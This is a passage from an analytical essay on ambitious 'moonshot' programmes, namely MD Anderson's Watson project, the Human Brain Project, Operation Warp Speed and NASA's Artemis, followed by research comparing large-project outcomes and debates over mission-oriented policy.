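MD Anderson, a University of Texas cancer centre in Houston, deliberately copied Kennedy when it announced its Moon Shots Program in September 2012, fifty years after he gave his best-known speech about the Moon at a university a mile away. According to MD Anderson (2012), the programme would start with eight cancers, might cost $3 billion in its first ten years, and aimed to raise patient survival significantly within the decade. The centre did not say by how much, and survival figures can mislead, as the National Cancer Institute's had in the 1970s.

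In October 2013 MD Anderson (2013) added IBM's Watson computer to what it called its "mission to eradicate cancer". Watson had become famous in 2011 by beating two champions on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. IBM and the centre were using it to build the Oncology Expert Advisor, which would read a patient's records and the medical literature, then suggest treatments and clinical trials to the doctor. They planned to begin with leukaemia. That November, in *The future of cancer treatment and research* (MD Anderson, 2013), the centre told patients that its doctors would use the tool "soon" and that it hoped to have the tool in every clinic eventually.

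#### What the auditors found

The project had begun in June 2012 with a $2.4 million contract for IBM. By the time it stopped, the centre had extended the contract 12 times and paid IBM about $39 million. It had also paid over $21 million to the consultancy PwC, and the total came to $62.1 million. CIO's *Texas hospital struggles to make IBM's Watson cure cancer* summarises what the university's auditors found:

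- The tool had started with one group of blood disorders. Managers added five kinds of leukaemia after eight months and lung cancer two years later.
- Almost all the spending went ahead without the approval of the university's board.
- The centre switched to a new system of patient records in 2016, and nobody adapted the tool to read it.
- No doctor was using the tool to treat patients in September 2016, and nobody had tried it outside MD Anderson.

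DOTmed also reports that the centre consistently set fees just below the level that required board approval and spent $11.59 million in donations it had not yet received.

The university's chancellor, William McRaven, acknowledged that the centre had paid contractors whether or not they completed the original work. He said that research goals naturally shift, and that the records were too incomplete to show whether the contractors had met the revised milestones. NASA's cargo programme had avoided a similar problem by paying only for results that passed a test specified in writing.

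#### Was the technology at fault?

The auditors reviewed contracts and payments and did not judge whether the tool worked. An IBM spokesperson called the project a success and said the centre could probably have used the tool. That is hard to reconcile with the audit, which records that IBM and the university agreed the tool was not ready for use with patients, even in research. MIT Technology Review's *A Reality Check for IBM's AI Ambitions* (2017) mostly blamed internal struggles over management and money, along with exaggerated claims by both partners.

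The technology was also weaker than the announcements had suggested. According to Dark Daily, the MD Anderson team reported in a 2018 paper that the tool was 90 to 96% accurate at finding plain facts, such as a diagnosis, in patients' records, but only 63 to 65% accurate when the order of events mattered, as in a history of treatments. A doctor cannot safely choose the next drug from a treatment history that is wrong a third of the time. Under Teller's rule, the team would have tested the tool on treatment histories first. The centre announced the tool to patients while the developers were still working on the problem.

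IBM ended its support in September 2016, and MD Anderson put the project on hold and looked for other contractors. The centre's president, Ronald DePinho, who had launched the Moon Shots Program, resigned in March 2017. Press reports linked his resignation to the Watson project, though the centre had also been losing money and cutting jobs. IBM sold most of its health data business in 2022.

### The Human Brain Project

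Henry Markram, a neuroscientist at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne, said in a 2009 talk that scientists could build a model of the human brain within ten years. In January 2013 the European Commission chose his Human Brain Project and a graphene project from six finalists, and promised each about €1 billion over a decade. Markram was still promising a simulated brain in ten years, which moved the date from 2019 to 2023.

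Markram wanted to simulate the brain cell by cell. A computer would store the electrical state of every neuron, calculate how each would change in the next fraction of a millisecond, and pass the resulting signals along the connections between them. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons and at least 100 trillion connections. Markram hoped the model would help researchers find treatments for mental disorders. Most existing drugs for these disorders came from trial and error.

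Many neuroscientists doubted that anyone knew enough to do this. In Scientific American's *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer*, Timothy O'Leary of the University of Cambridge says he thinks the project might not have been funded without a "ridiculously ambitious goal". DARPA's director reasoned similarly in 1983, when he insisted on military products with deadlines to win over Congress.

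#### The open letter

In 2014 Markram and the two other members of the project's executive committee removed cognitive neuroscience, the study of how the brain produces abilities such as memory and language, from the core programme. Eighteen laboratories left. That July more than 150 scientists signed an open letter to the Commission, criticising the project's science and management and threatening a boycott. The letter soon had more than 800 signatures.

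The project's board asked Wolfgang Marquardt, head of the German research centre at Jülich, to lead a mediation by 27 scientists from inside and outside the project. The panel was not fully independent, because Jülich was a partner in the project. Even so, Scientific American's *Why the Human Brain Project Went Wrong* (2015) reports that all but two members agreed with the critics almost point by point. In March 2015 the panel recommended setting concrete objectives that the project could reach in the time it had, cutting the number of priorities, bringing back cognitive neuroscience, and opening part of the budget to competition. The article traces the trouble partly to the original award, which it calls a political black box in Brussels.

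Grant reported that month in *Human Brain Project Reviewed* that Commission reviewers also wanted changes in how the project made decisions. Yet in slides from September, the Human Brain Project (2015) described the Commission's review as positive and said the project had met many of its first-year goals.

The board had already dissolved the three-person committee in February and given its powers to a board of 22. The project then restored cognitive neuroscience and opened more of its work to competition. Its senior managers changed several more times before 2020.

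#### One project, several goals

From 2016 the project concentrated on building tools for other researchers. It launched six computing platforms and later joined them into EBRAINS, an online collection of brain data, maps, models and software. Whether this was a retreat depends on which statement of the original goal one uses.

| Source of the goal | What it was | Position in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
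| Markram's public claim | Simulate the whole human brain at the level of cells within a decade | Not achieved |
| The grant proposal | Build a shared computing infrastructure, and "ultimately" reproduce the brain's computing abilities | Infrastructure built; the rest not achieved |
| The consortium's summary in 2012 | Lay the technical foundations for a new kind of brain research that relies on computing | Achieved, according to the project |

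The project's defenders can therefore correctly say that its written aims never included a simulated brain by 2023. The American campaign against cancer had a similar gap between the 1971 law and the promise of a cure by 1976. In both cases the promise won public attention, and defenders cited the cautious wording when people asked about results. But the Human Brain Project's founder and first director made the promise himself, so the project cannot fairly blame outsiders for the expectation.

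#### When is a brain simulated?

Nobody had agreed on a completion test for Markram's claim, and writing one would have been difficult, partly because it would have had to specify a level of detail. The project's researchers did run models of a whole human brain, in which a few equations describe the average activity of each region, so by a loose definition they had simulated a brain. They got much less far at the level of cells. One of their most detailed models covers CA1, a part of the brain involved in memory, with about 5 million neurons and 40 billion connections. That is about one in every 17,000 neurons in the human brain.

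The other problem is deciding what the simulation should have to reproduce. Nobody can record every cell in a living human brain, so there is no full set of measurements to check a model against. A model also has so many adjustable numbers that its builders can often tune it to match existing recordings, even if the brain works differently. A fair test would require the model to predict new recordings to an accuracy agreed in advance. This would be hard even for a simple animal. Biologists published a nearly complete wiring diagram of a worm with 302 neurons in 1986, but when the Human Brain Project ended they still could not reproduce all of the worm's behaviour from it.

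The genome project had also started with tools, but its planners estimated the cost of each stage and specified what it should produce. The Human Brain Project could have set similar targets, such as predicting how a small piece of mouse brain responds to a new signal. Its epilepsy work came closest to having one. Researchers scan a patient's brain, build a model of it and use the model to estimate where seizures begin. A clinical trial that started in 2019 recruited 356 people at 11 French hospitals to test whether the models make surgery more successful. The results will be informative either way, but they had not appeared by mid-2024, after the project had ended.

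#### What it cost

Published figures for the project's cost range from €406 million to $1.6 billion, mainly because they measure different things. The highest is the project's initial estimate of €1.19 billion, converted into dollars. The €1 billion that many articles quote is the budget promised in 2013, and Upworthy Science's *How the Human Brain Project Built a Mind of its Own* mistakenly reports it as money received. The project received €607 million, of which the European Union paid €406 million and partners the rest.

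The official 2024 assessment wrongly describes all €607 million of the Human Brain Project's funding as EU money. The project's *Pioneering Digital Neuroscience* says the sum includes partners' contributions, and *Final Human Brain Project Summit* (2023), a notice from the European Office of Cyprus, puts the EU's share at just over €400 million.

The project therefore got about 60% of the money it was promised. Research Professional News reported that the mediators had already warned in 2015 of reduced EU funding, growing scientific goals and national agencies that were reluctant to join. The shortfall probably reduced what the project could deliver, but more money would not have supplied the knowledge needed to simulate a brain by 2023.

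#### The case for what it delivered

The project's strongest result is probably its atlas of the human brain. Researchers cut donated brains into slices a fiftieth of a millimetre thick, stained the cells, and combined the images into three-dimensional maps of more than 200 areas. The maps show how much each area varies from person to person. The project also produced more than 3,000 publications, two kinds of computer that imitate networks of neurons, and research on implants that helped paralysed people walk. By September 2023 EBRAINS had 8,475 returning users from 1,491 institutions.

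Pipa, Chiappalone and colleagues (2024), in *Human Brain Project 10 Years Assessment*, a report by five experts for the European Commission, concluded that the project had transformed several fields. Katrin Amunts, its scientific director from 2016, welcomed this as outside recognition, according to EBRAINS's *Independent expert report*. The five scientists knew the project well because they had followed and evaluated it throughout, but they were assessing it for its funder. They reported that it exceeded 9 of its 15 performance targets, particularly those for the number of institutions using EBRAINS. Such targets measure how widely the tools were used, not how much the project improved understanding of the brain. The experts did not estimate what the same money would have achieved as ordinary research grants.

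Some scientists who knew the project were less impressed. Yves Frégnac, a member, said he saw "bits of the brain", not the brain. Fred Wolf, who left after signing the open letter, had expected ten years' work to produce a conceptual breakthrough. John Ngai, who directs the American government's brain research programme, defended the emphasis on collecting data. He thinks large projects need not be moonshots when the steps towards the goal are uncertain.

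In March 2023 the Commission turned down a €38 million application to keep EBRAINS running. It reopened the competition in June, and in January 2024 it granted the same amount to run the service until 2026.

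## 2017–2026: Operation Warp Speed and the return to the Moon

The Human Brain Project had ten years and no agreed test for its best-known promise. The first Trump administration set two goals that were much easier to check, with much shorter deadlines. In March 2019 Vice President Mike Pence told NASA to land astronauts on the Moon within five years. NASA now hopes to do so in 2028. In May 2020 the government launched Operation Warp Speed, which aimed to have 300 million doses of a Covid-19 vaccine by January 2021. The United States had two highly effective vaccines in use a little over seven months after the launch, but only about a fifth of the doses were ready on time.

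### Which vaccine goal?

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal programmes for Congress. GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021) takes the programme's goal from the health department's website: 300 million doses, "with initial doses available by January 2021". In other statements in 2020, the government promised all 300 million by that month. The programme had delivered initial doses by then but fell far short of 300 million.

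The rules for choosing vaccines suggest that the programme's leaders did not expect 300 million doses by January 2021. A candidate needed promising early data and had to be able to start a large trial between July and November 2020. Its maker had to show it could reliably produce more than 100 million doses by mid-2021. Three successful companies that only just met this condition would have reached 300 million about six months after the public date. Apollo's managers had worked to an internal date two years before Kennedy's deadline, but the date the vaccine programme's leaders used to choose companies was later than their public one.

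### Six candidates of three types

The defence and health departments, which ran the programme together, backed six candidate vaccines. All of them train the immune system to recognise the spike protein, which the coronavirus uses to enter human cells. Messenger RNA (mRNA) vaccines use tiny particles of fat to carry instructions that the patient's own cells follow to make the spike. Viral vector vaccines deliver similar instructions inside a harmless version of a cold virus. Protein vaccines contain the spike itself, plus an ingredient that strengthens the immune response.

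The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines, can authorise a product in an emergency before it has granted a full licence.

| Company | Type | Doses per person | FDA emergency authorisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pfizer and BioNTech | mRNA | 2 | 11 December 2020 |
| Moderna | mRNA | 2 | 18 December 2020 |
| Janssen | Viral vector | 1 | 27 February 2021 |
| Novavax | Protein | 2 | 13 July 2022 |
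| AstraZeneca | Viral vector | 2 | Never, though Britain authorised it in December 2020 |
| Sanofi and GSK | Protein | 2 | Never |

Of the vaccine types in Operation Warp Speed, only the protein type had already produced licensed vaccines, according to GAO. A cautious government would have funded only that type, and Americans would have waited until the summer of 2022 for a vaccine from the programme.

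The government paid for six vaccine candidates to raise the chance that at least one would work in time. If, for example, each had a 30% chance and they succeeded or failed independently, the chance that at least one would work was 1 − 0.7⁶, or 88%.

Vaccines of the same type can fail for the same reason, though. Suppose each type has a 60% chance of suiting this virus, and each candidate of a suitable type has a 50% chance of working, so each candidate again has a 30% chance overall. With six candidates of one type, the chance that at least one works is 0.6 × (1 − 0.5⁶), or 59%. With two candidates of each of three types, the chance that a given pair includes a success is 0.6 × (1 − 0.5²), or 45%, and the chance that at least one of the three pairs does is 1 − 0.55³, or 83%. Spreading the money over types therefore matters about as much as adding candidates.

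These probabilities are made up, but they also show when parallel development is worth the money. In the independent case, the sixth candidate raises the chance of success by five percentage points. The government had committed about $13 billion by the end of 2020, or roughly $2.2 billion per candidate. At that price, a sixth candidate would pay for itself if a timely vaccine was worth more than about $43 billion. For comparison, a single relief law that Congress passed in March 2020 provided over $2 trillion.

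### Building factories before the results

Vaccine companies usually finish one stage before paying for the next, because the later stages cost the most and most candidates fail. Operation Warp Speed paid for large-scale manufacturing to begin while the trials were still running. This shortened the wait for doses after a successful trial without changing the trial itself. If a vaccine failed, the government would throw its doses away at taxpayers' expense.

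The contracts divided the risk differently. Pfizer took no federal money to develop its vaccine. In July 2020 it signed a $1.95 billion contract for 100 million doses, which the government would pay for only if the FDA allowed their use and Pfizer delivered them. The contract gave Pfizer a guaranteed buyer, much as NASA's cargo contracts had done for SpaceX, but left it with the cost of failure. Moderna received federal money for development as well as an advance order.

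Officials also used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets agencies have their orders filled before others, on 18 supply contracts. Army engineers oversaw the expansion of factories, and the State Department sped up visas for foreign technicians.

### What the trials skipped and what they kept

Companies test a vaccine on people in three phases. Phase 1 checks safety in a few dozen volunteers, phase 2 looks for short-term side effects and signs of a useful response in up to a few hundred, and phase 3 measures protection in thousands. One company told GAO that it would normally spend about six months reviewing phase 2 data before starting phase 3, but this time took three weeks. All five companies that had started phase 3 by January 2021 did so before finishing phase 1. Some ran animal studies alongside human trials, or relied on animal studies of other vaccines of the same type.

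They still collected safety data from small groups before starting full-sized trials. Pfizer's large trial had about 44,000 volunteers, half of whom received a placebo. When the company applied to the FDA, 170 volunteers had fallen ill with Covid-19, 162 of them in the placebo group and 8 in the vaccine group. Because the groups were equal in size, efficacy was 1 − 8/162, or 95%. Moderna's result was about 94%, and the FDA had asked for at least 50%. The pandemic made the trials faster because so many people were catching the virus that autumn, whereas reaching 170 cases takes years when a disease is rare.

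The FDA authorised the vaccines after a median of two months of safety monitoring, whereas a licence normally requires at least six. The vaccines met the usual standard of evidence that they worked, but less was known about how long protection would last. Finding rare side effects depends more on how many people are vaccinated than on how long they are monitored. Early reports suggested about 11 severe allergic reactions per million doses of Pfizer's vaccine. Its trial gave volunteers roughly 44,000 doses, so researchers would have expected about half a case, however long they waited.

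### The targets and the results

The number of doses that companies had released by the end of January 2021 comes from GAO, and the figures for deliveries and injections come from the daily tallies of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC).

| Target | Result |
|---|---|
| First doses by January 2021 | First injections outside trials on 14 December 2020 |
| 20 million people with a first dose by the end of 2020 | About 2.8 million |
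| 300 million doses by January 2021 | 63.7 million released by 31 January; 300 million delivered by late April |
| 200 million doses from Pfizer and Moderna by 31 March 2021 | About 195 million delivered, including some from Janssen |

By 31 January about 25 million Americans had received at least one dose. The new administration had by then dropped the name Operation Warp Speed, as GAO notes, but kept the contracts. The programme was about three months late on its stricter goal, a short delay compared with most programmes in this history.

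### Why injections lagged behind approval

Manufacturing problems caused part of the shortfall. Staff at one vaccine factory told GAO they waited 4 to 12 weeks for materials that used to arrive within a week, and industry groups said too few factories could put finished vaccine into sterile vials. Experienced workers were also scarce. Money could ease these problems but not remove them by January, because buyers around the world were competing for the same supplies.

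The other part was in vaccinating people. At the end of December states had received about 12 million doses and used less than a quarter of them. Vaccination depended on thousands of hospitals, pharmacies and local health departments, whereas trials had depended on a few companies and one regulator. In September GAO had recommended that the federal health department set a timetable for a national distribution plan, but by January the department had still not fully responded. The government had committed $13 billion to vaccines. State officials had asked for $8.4 billion to run vaccinations, but they received about $340 million before Congress voted for nearly $9 billion on 21 December.

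States also did not know how many doses to expect. General Gustave Perna, who ran the programme's logistics, apologised in December for giving them forecasts that included doses not yet cleared for release. A later GAO report on the first months of vaccination described further problems and federal steps to fix them.

By spring 2021, supply was no longer the main limit on vaccination. President Biden wanted 70% of adults to have had at least one dose by 4 July. The country had reached only 67% by then, because many of the remaining adults did not want a vaccine, and it reached 70% about a month later. Richard Nelson warned about problems that depend on millions of people changing their behaviour, and his warning applies here, although vaccines do well on his later rules for technological fixes.

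### How much was ready beforehand

Scientists published the genetic sequence of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020. Moderna injected its first volunteer on 16 March, two months before Operation Warp Speed existed. It could move that fast because researchers had spent years on related viruses and had learned how to hold a spike protein in the shape that best trains the immune system. Since 2005, others had worked out how to stop injected mRNA from causing severe inflammation, and DARPA had funded Moderna in 2013. All six companies told GAO that they relied on earlier work on their type of vaccine to support steps they would normally have had to repeat. One could draw on more than ten earlier animal safety studies.

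The seven months were therefore spent testing and manufacturing vaccines whose main ingredients already existed. In 1984 the American health secretary, Margaret Heckler, hoped to have an AIDS vaccine ready for testing in about two years. After decades of well-funded research, there is still no licensed vaccine, because HIV is much harder for the immune system to clear than the coronavirus and researchers had no similar design to adapt.

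It is less clear how much the programme changed. BioNTech and Pfizer had begun work before it started, and Britain authorised their vaccine on 2 December, nine days before the FDA. Their vaccine would probably have arrived at about the same time without Operation Warp Speed. The government probably had a larger effect on Moderna, a small company that had never sold a product, and on the number of doses available to Americans in early 2021.

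### From Constellation to Artemis

Pence's order to NASA was the second modern attempt to return to the Moon. The first, President George W. Bush's Constellation programme, had a 2020 deadline and included two new rockets, a lander and a crew capsule named Orion. A 2009 review concluded that the programme needed about $3 billion more a year. President Barack Obama cancelled it in 2010, after NASA had spent about $9 billion, and asked the agency to send astronauts to an asteroid by 2025 instead.

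Congress objected, partly to protect jobs at the companies that had built the space shuttle. It kept Orion and ordered a large new rocket, the Space Launch System (SLS), which had to reuse shuttle and Constellation contracts and parts where practical. The law set a goal of having the rocket ready by the end of 2016, but it first flew in November 2022. Its early flights use engines left over from the shuttles. Despite this reuse, NASA's inspector general, who audits the agency, estimated in 2021 that each of the first four launches of SLS and Orion would cost $4.1 billion.

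President Donald Trump made the Moon NASA's goal again in December 2017, and in 2019 the agency named the programme Artemis. President Barack Obama had cancelled its predecessor, Constellation, but President Joe Biden kept Artemis. The planned landing date changed repeatedly.

| When | Who set the date | Landing date |
|---|---|---|
| January 2004 | President Bush | 2020 |
| April 2010 | President Obama | No landing; an asteroid by 2025 |
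| 2018 | NASA | 2028 |
| March 2019 | Vice President Pence | 2024 |
| November 2021 | NASA | 2025 |
| January 2024 | NASA | September 2026 |
| December 2024 | NASA | Mid-2027 |
| December 2025 | President Trump | 2028 |

Moon Monday, a newsletter on lunar exploration, reports that the latest change to the target date came in an executive order that also called for a lunar outpost by 2030. NASA says it had been working towards early 2028 since mid-2025. The target is again 2028, as it was before Pence told NASA to speed up.

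### Why 2024 was out of reach

Kennedy's deadline was close to NASA's own forecast, but Pence's was four years earlier than NASA's and fell at the end of what would have been Trump's second consecutive term. NASA asked for about $3.3 billion for lunar landers for 2021, but Congress provided only $850 million. NASA had hoped to pay two companies to develop competing landers but could afford only one, and in April 2021 it gave SpaceX a $2.9 billion contract with fixed payments for milestones.

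SpaceX won its lander contract in April 2021, less than four years before the end of 2024, the target year for the landing. NASA chose the builder of Apollo's lunar module in November 1962, 80 months before the first landing. At that pace, SpaceX would land in December 2027. The 2024 date was therefore already hopeless when SpaceX got the contract, and even a landing in early 2028 would require it to work almost as fast as Apollo's contractor.

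SpaceX's task is also different. Its lander is a version of Starship. According to Scientific American, it would stand 172 feet tall, could carry up to 100 tons of cargo and would lower astronauts to the surface on an elevator. Starship uses most of its fuel to reach orbit, so SpaceX must launch several tankers to refill it before it can go to the Moon. Nobody has refuelled a spacecraft on that scale. Three Starship test flights in a row failed in 2025, and according to Moon Monday, the lander sets the pace for the whole programme. NASA had added a second company, Blue Origin, in 2023.

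### Apollo's money and Artemis's

Casey Dreier, who runs space policy at the Planetary Society, estimates that Apollo cost about $290 billion in 2025 dollars up to its first landing. Dreier's *3 charts that show how Artemis compares to Apollo* (2026) projects about $105 billion for Artemis from the end of 2017 to a landing in 2028. The projection uses the president's 2026 budget request and the extra money Congress voted in 2025 (Planetary Society, *Artemis vs. Apollo*).

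On these figures Artemis would cost a little over a third as much as Apollo. However, counting from 2017 leaves out more than $20 billion that NASA had already spent on SLS and Orion. The total is also higher than the $66 billion implied by Dreier's average of about $6 billion a year over eleven years, probably because it includes projects that the average leaves out. Neither problem is large enough to close the gap with Apollo.

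Artemis's funding has differed from Apollo's in timing as well as amount. Apollo's annual funding rose tenfold in its first few years, to a peak of about $42 billion in today's money, while Artemis's stayed roughly flat, whatever problems its engineers faced. Dreier thinks this helps explain why Artemis has taken so long. He also notes that NASA can now use private launch companies, fixed-price contracts and existing launch sites, so Artemis should need less money than Apollo did.

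NASA has fewer of its own staff to supervise the work than it had in 1964, when its civil service reached nearly 35,000, up from about 10,000 in 1960. About one in five employees left in 2025, and roughly 14,000 remain.

### The 2026 redesign

Artemis I flew around the Moon without a crew in November 2022. Artemis II took four astronauts around it in April 2026, the first people to go there since 1972. The original plan was to land on the next flight.

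In February 2026 Jared Isaacman, NASA's new administrator, changed the plan. According to CBS News' *NASA announces major overhaul of Artemis moon program amid safety concerns, delays*, he announced the change two days after NASA's independent safety panel warned that the planned landing mission involved too many "firsts". Artemis III will now stay in Earth orbit, where astronauts will practise docking with one or both landers and check the landers' life support, communications and engines. The first landing moves to Artemis IV. NASA also cancelled a more powerful upper stage for SLS so that later missions could use nearly the same rocket as earlier ones (NASA, 2026).

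The new plan is closer to Apollo, which tested its lander in Earth orbit on Apollo 9. "We didn't go right to Apollo 11," Isaacman said, as quoted in The Space Review. Apollo cut test flights to meet its deadline, but still flew a second crewed rehearsal, Apollo 10, which took a lander close to the Moon's surface. Artemis has no equivalent crewed flight. It relies on SpaceX and Blue Origin to land on the Moon first without a crew.

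The Space Review adds that neither lander would have been ready to put a crew on the Moon in 2027, so NASA had to move the landing in any case. NASA rescoped the mission, but it did so openly and gave sound reasons. The mission's name can still mislead, because NASA could complete Artemis III in 2027 without the crewed landing it had promised under that name for years.

The redesign also led NASA to abandon much earlier work. NASA's inspector general found that contracts for equipment the agency no longer plans to use had reached $5.9 billion (Dinner, 2026, *NASA's canceled Artemis hardware contracts reached $5.9 billion, audit finds*). That equipment includes a stage adapter, which connects sections of the rocket and was on course to cost nearly half a billion dollars. NASA has also set aside Gateway, a planned space station in lunar orbit, in favour of a base on the surface. *What Comes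 Next for Artemis?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, puts the contracts for Gateway alone at about $4.4 billion.

### The schedule in late 2026

Two months after the redesign, IFLScience reported that Artemis III had slipped to late 2027. In September 2026 Isaacman told staff that it was about three months behind schedule and that a launch in summer 2027 was the "best-case scenario", according to *Artemis III delays could threaten landing on the moon in 2028* (Sauers, 2026). *NASA lays out plan for Artemis 3 moon-lander test flight* (Wall, 2026) reports that at a briefing on 23 October NASA still aimed for that summer but gave no firm date. The flight should last 14 days. It will use a dummy upper stage because NASA has only one real stage of the current type left and is saving it for the landing mission, according to *NASA provides some details about Artemis III, but hard decisions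 remain* (Ars Technica, 2026).

NASA says a summer launch would leave room for two landing attempts in 2028, on Artemis IV and V. That would require launching SLS about every eight or nine months. NASA's goal is every ten months, according to *Artemis 3 has been pushed to late 2027* (2026), and the only interval so far, between Artemis I and II, was more than 40 months. One landing in 2028 is therefore a more realistic hope than two. CBS News' *NASA says Artemis program adjustments improve shot at 2028 moon landing* (2026) reports that NASA will wait for test results before choosing between SpaceX's lander and Blue Origin's.

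Auditors have warned about the lander for years. In 2023 GAO thought a landing was more likely in early 2027 than in 2025, NASA's official date, and even that proved too optimistic. CSIS reports that the inspector general warned in 2026 that the lander might not be ready for 2028. By then SpaceX had not transferred fuel between ships in orbit or sent an uncrewed lander to the Moon. Internal SpaceX documents that leaked in November 2025 gave September 2028 as the earliest date for a crewed landing, according to IFLScience. The launch sites also need about $1 billion of upgrades, according to a separate audit reported in *NASA's aging infrastructure can't handle Artemis launches without $1 billion in upgrades* (Dinner, 2026).

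Isaacman blames inertia and past decisions more than money. In a speech reproduced in Cowing (2026), *Comments By NASA Administrator Jared Isaacman On 23 October 2026*, he said NASA should return to the pace of Apollo, which went from Apollo 7 to Apollo 11 in nine months. He also said China would within three years have the equipment to land astronauts on the Moon. He is partly right about the causes, since Congress chose SLS's design to benefit its suppliers, but Apollo had spent its money early and by 1968 had several finished rockets ready to fly.

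In the seven and a half years since March 2019, the planned landing date has slipped by about four years. At that rate, astronauts would land around the middle of 2031. This estimate is crude because the delays came in jumps and because NASA now has a rocket and capsule that have carried people around the Moon, though it still has no lander that has flown there.

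## What studies of many programmes show

Artemis alone cannot show whether it slipped because of its design, its flat budget or a date that was unrealistic from the start. Some researchers have therefore compared the outcomes of many programmes. In one collection, about one large project in 200 delivered everything its planners promised, while in another, four out of five finished missions succeeded. Most of the gap comes from how each team defined success.

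### One project in 200

Bent Flyvbjerg, an Oxford professor who studies large projects, has built a database comparing projects' promised results with their actual results. His co-author Dan Gardner told Mind Tools (2023) that it covers more than 16,000 projects of about 24 kinds, from dams and IT systems to the Olympic Games. According to their summary for the Next Big Idea Club, nearly 48% finished on budget, 8.5% finished on budget and on time, and 0.5% finished on budget and on time and delivered the expected benefits. Businesses misjudge big investments as readily as governments do, according to The Wall Street Journal's *‘How Big Things Get Done’ Review* (2023).

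The last figure comes from a strict test, which a railway that opens a month late fails just as a bankrupt one does. The test also needs three kinds of data on each project, and those are scarce. *The Cost-Benefit Fallacy* (Flyvbjerg and Bester, 2021) analysed 2,062 public works in 104 countries, but had figures for both costs and benefits on only 327 of them. It compared the final cost, adjusted for inflation, with the estimate officials had when they decided to build. The average overrun ranged from 24% for roads to 85% for dams. Railways cost 40% more than planned and carried 34% fewer passengers. Benefits were much closer to forecast than costs, averaging 94% of what planners had predicted. Cost overruns had not shrunk over 86 years.

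The sample probably makes projects look better than they are, because badly run ones often keep their records private. Another bias would produce overruns even if every estimate were honest. Suppose ten projects would each cost $100 million, and engineers' estimates for them spread evenly from $80 million to $120 million. If officials approve the five with the lowest estimates, all five will go over budget. Flyvbjerg and Bester acknowledge this bias but say statistics can hardly correct for it, because projects that were never built have no final cost. Governments choose moonshots in the same way, so early estimates such as the $7 billion for Apollo are low partly because higher ones would have been less likely to be taken seriously.

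Flyvbjerg's projects are mostly roads, dams and buildings that use known technology, so his averages are a poor guide to research programmes. The closest he has come to moonshots is a comparison of 203 space missions. Ansar and Flyvbjerg (2022), in *How to Solve Big Problems*, argue that projects which repeat a standard design beat one-off projects, and report that SpaceX worked ten times more cheaply and twice as fast as NASA. The average overrun was 90% on 118 NASA missions and 1.1% on 16 SpaceX missions, according to Quartz's *An Oxford case study explains why SpaceX is more efficient than NASA*. But SpaceX sells the same launch service repeatedly, while NASA often builds a single probe to do something new, such as a first landing, where it cannot repeat an earlier mission.

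### Four missions in five

Batbaatar, Larsson and colleagues (2024), in *The State of the Entrepreneurial State*, searched for every paper that used data to describe a government mission. They found only 28, covering 49 missions, as most papers on government missions were purely conceptual. They coded each mission from its description in the paper. By their count, 29 were still going, 16 had succeeded and 4 had failed, so 80% of the finished missions had succeeded.

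The team does not believe this figure, because scholars prefer to write about successes and agencies play down their failures. Some authors have also applied the word "mission" in hindsight to programmes that turned out well, such as the spread of high-yield crops in Mexico and South Asia. None of the papers weighed benefits against costs or examined what else the money could have done, so "success" here means only that somebody described the programme favourably.

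The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, defines missions as measurable, ambitious targets with a time limit, and most of the 49 did not qualify. One aimed to "establish a vital and innovative biotechnology landscape", and another entry was a statistical study of whether defence money raises economic growth. Only 25 had a deadline, and at least four overran theirs. The same team's *How Fares the Entrepreneurial State?* (2024) extended the review to 51 missions and drew much the same conclusions.

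Batbaatar and colleagues found that technological and agricultural missions succeeded more often than social or ecological ones, which fits Richard Nelson's argument in *The Moon and the Ghetto*. But many of the ecological missions run until the 2030s or 2050, so they have not had time to succeed. Technological programmes can also fail, as the Metroliner, an American attempt at high-speed passenger trains, did in the same years that Apollo succeeded.

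### The dispute over mission policy

Mariana Mazzucato argues for missions on the grounds that innovation needs a direction and only a government can set one for the whole economy. In her account, the gains then spread well beyond the original goal, as happened with the internet. In its 2021 study of mission policies, the OECD makes the more modest argument that their main value is in getting ministries, agencies and companies that normally work separately to pursue one target. It also warns of "mission capture", in which established companies steer the programme towards what they already do.

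The most direct attack on this view is Henrekson, Sandström and Stenkula (2024), in *Seven Reasons Why Mission-Oriented Innovation Policies Seldom Work in Practice*. Their reasons are that:

- central programmes cannot solve complicated social problems;
- politicians and officials partly serve their own interests;
- they lack the information to design a mission well;
- companies and lobby groups capture the money;
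- public support distorts competition;
- companies take bigger risks when taxpayers bear the losses;
- nobody counts what the money could have achieved elsewhere.

Self-interested officials, lobbying, distorted competition and reckless recipients are problems of government spending in general. They count against missions only if they affect missions more than ordinary grants, and Henrekson and colleagues do not compare the two. The arguments about complicated problems and missing information are stronger because they explain why a goal with a deadline can fail where long-term research might not.

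The evidence comes mainly from cases chosen because they failed or had been overrated, including an American campaign to end homelessness, foreign aid, and Brazil's attempt to build a shipbuilding industry. This creates the opposite bias to studying only Apollo. Henrekson and colleagues admit that they argue from particular examples, but believe their conclusions "have a high degree of general validity". They were more careful in *Learning from Overrated Mission-Oriented Innovation Policies* (2023), where they said they did not aim to generalise from its three historical cases alone. That paper also wrongly gives one of the three, Nixon's cancer programme, a 1976 deadline that was not in the 1971 Act.

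Another of the three is Sweden's Million Programme. In 1965 the government set out to build a million homes in ten years, in a country of about 7.5 million people, and it built 1,006,000. A report from Vinnova, the Swedish innovation agency, to which Mazzucato contributed, calls this "broadly successful" and compares it with Apollo. Henrekson and colleagues point to about 20,000 flats that stood empty in the early 1970s, to buildings later demolished with public money, and to rent control, which they think caused the housing shortage in the first place. Both sides accept the number of homes but disagree about whether the goal was worth meeting, which counting the goals met cannot settle.

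The third case is similar. In 1995 President Bill Clinton set a target of 67.5% home ownership among American households by 2000, and the country came within a fraction of a point of it. Ownership reached 69% in 2005, then fell back to its mid-1990s level after the financial crisis. Henrekson and colleagues blame the crisis partly on Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two mortgage companies that the government pushed to lend to more people. The official inquiry concluded in 2011 that they contributed to the crisis but were not a primary cause.

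Mazzucato rejects the argument from self-interest as lacking evidence. Henrekson and colleagues offer some evidence in a study from their own collection, which found that agencies running missions describe them too positively and leave out less flattering evaluations. This supports the limited conclusion that nobody should rely on an agency's own account of its results.

### Did the wider economy gain?

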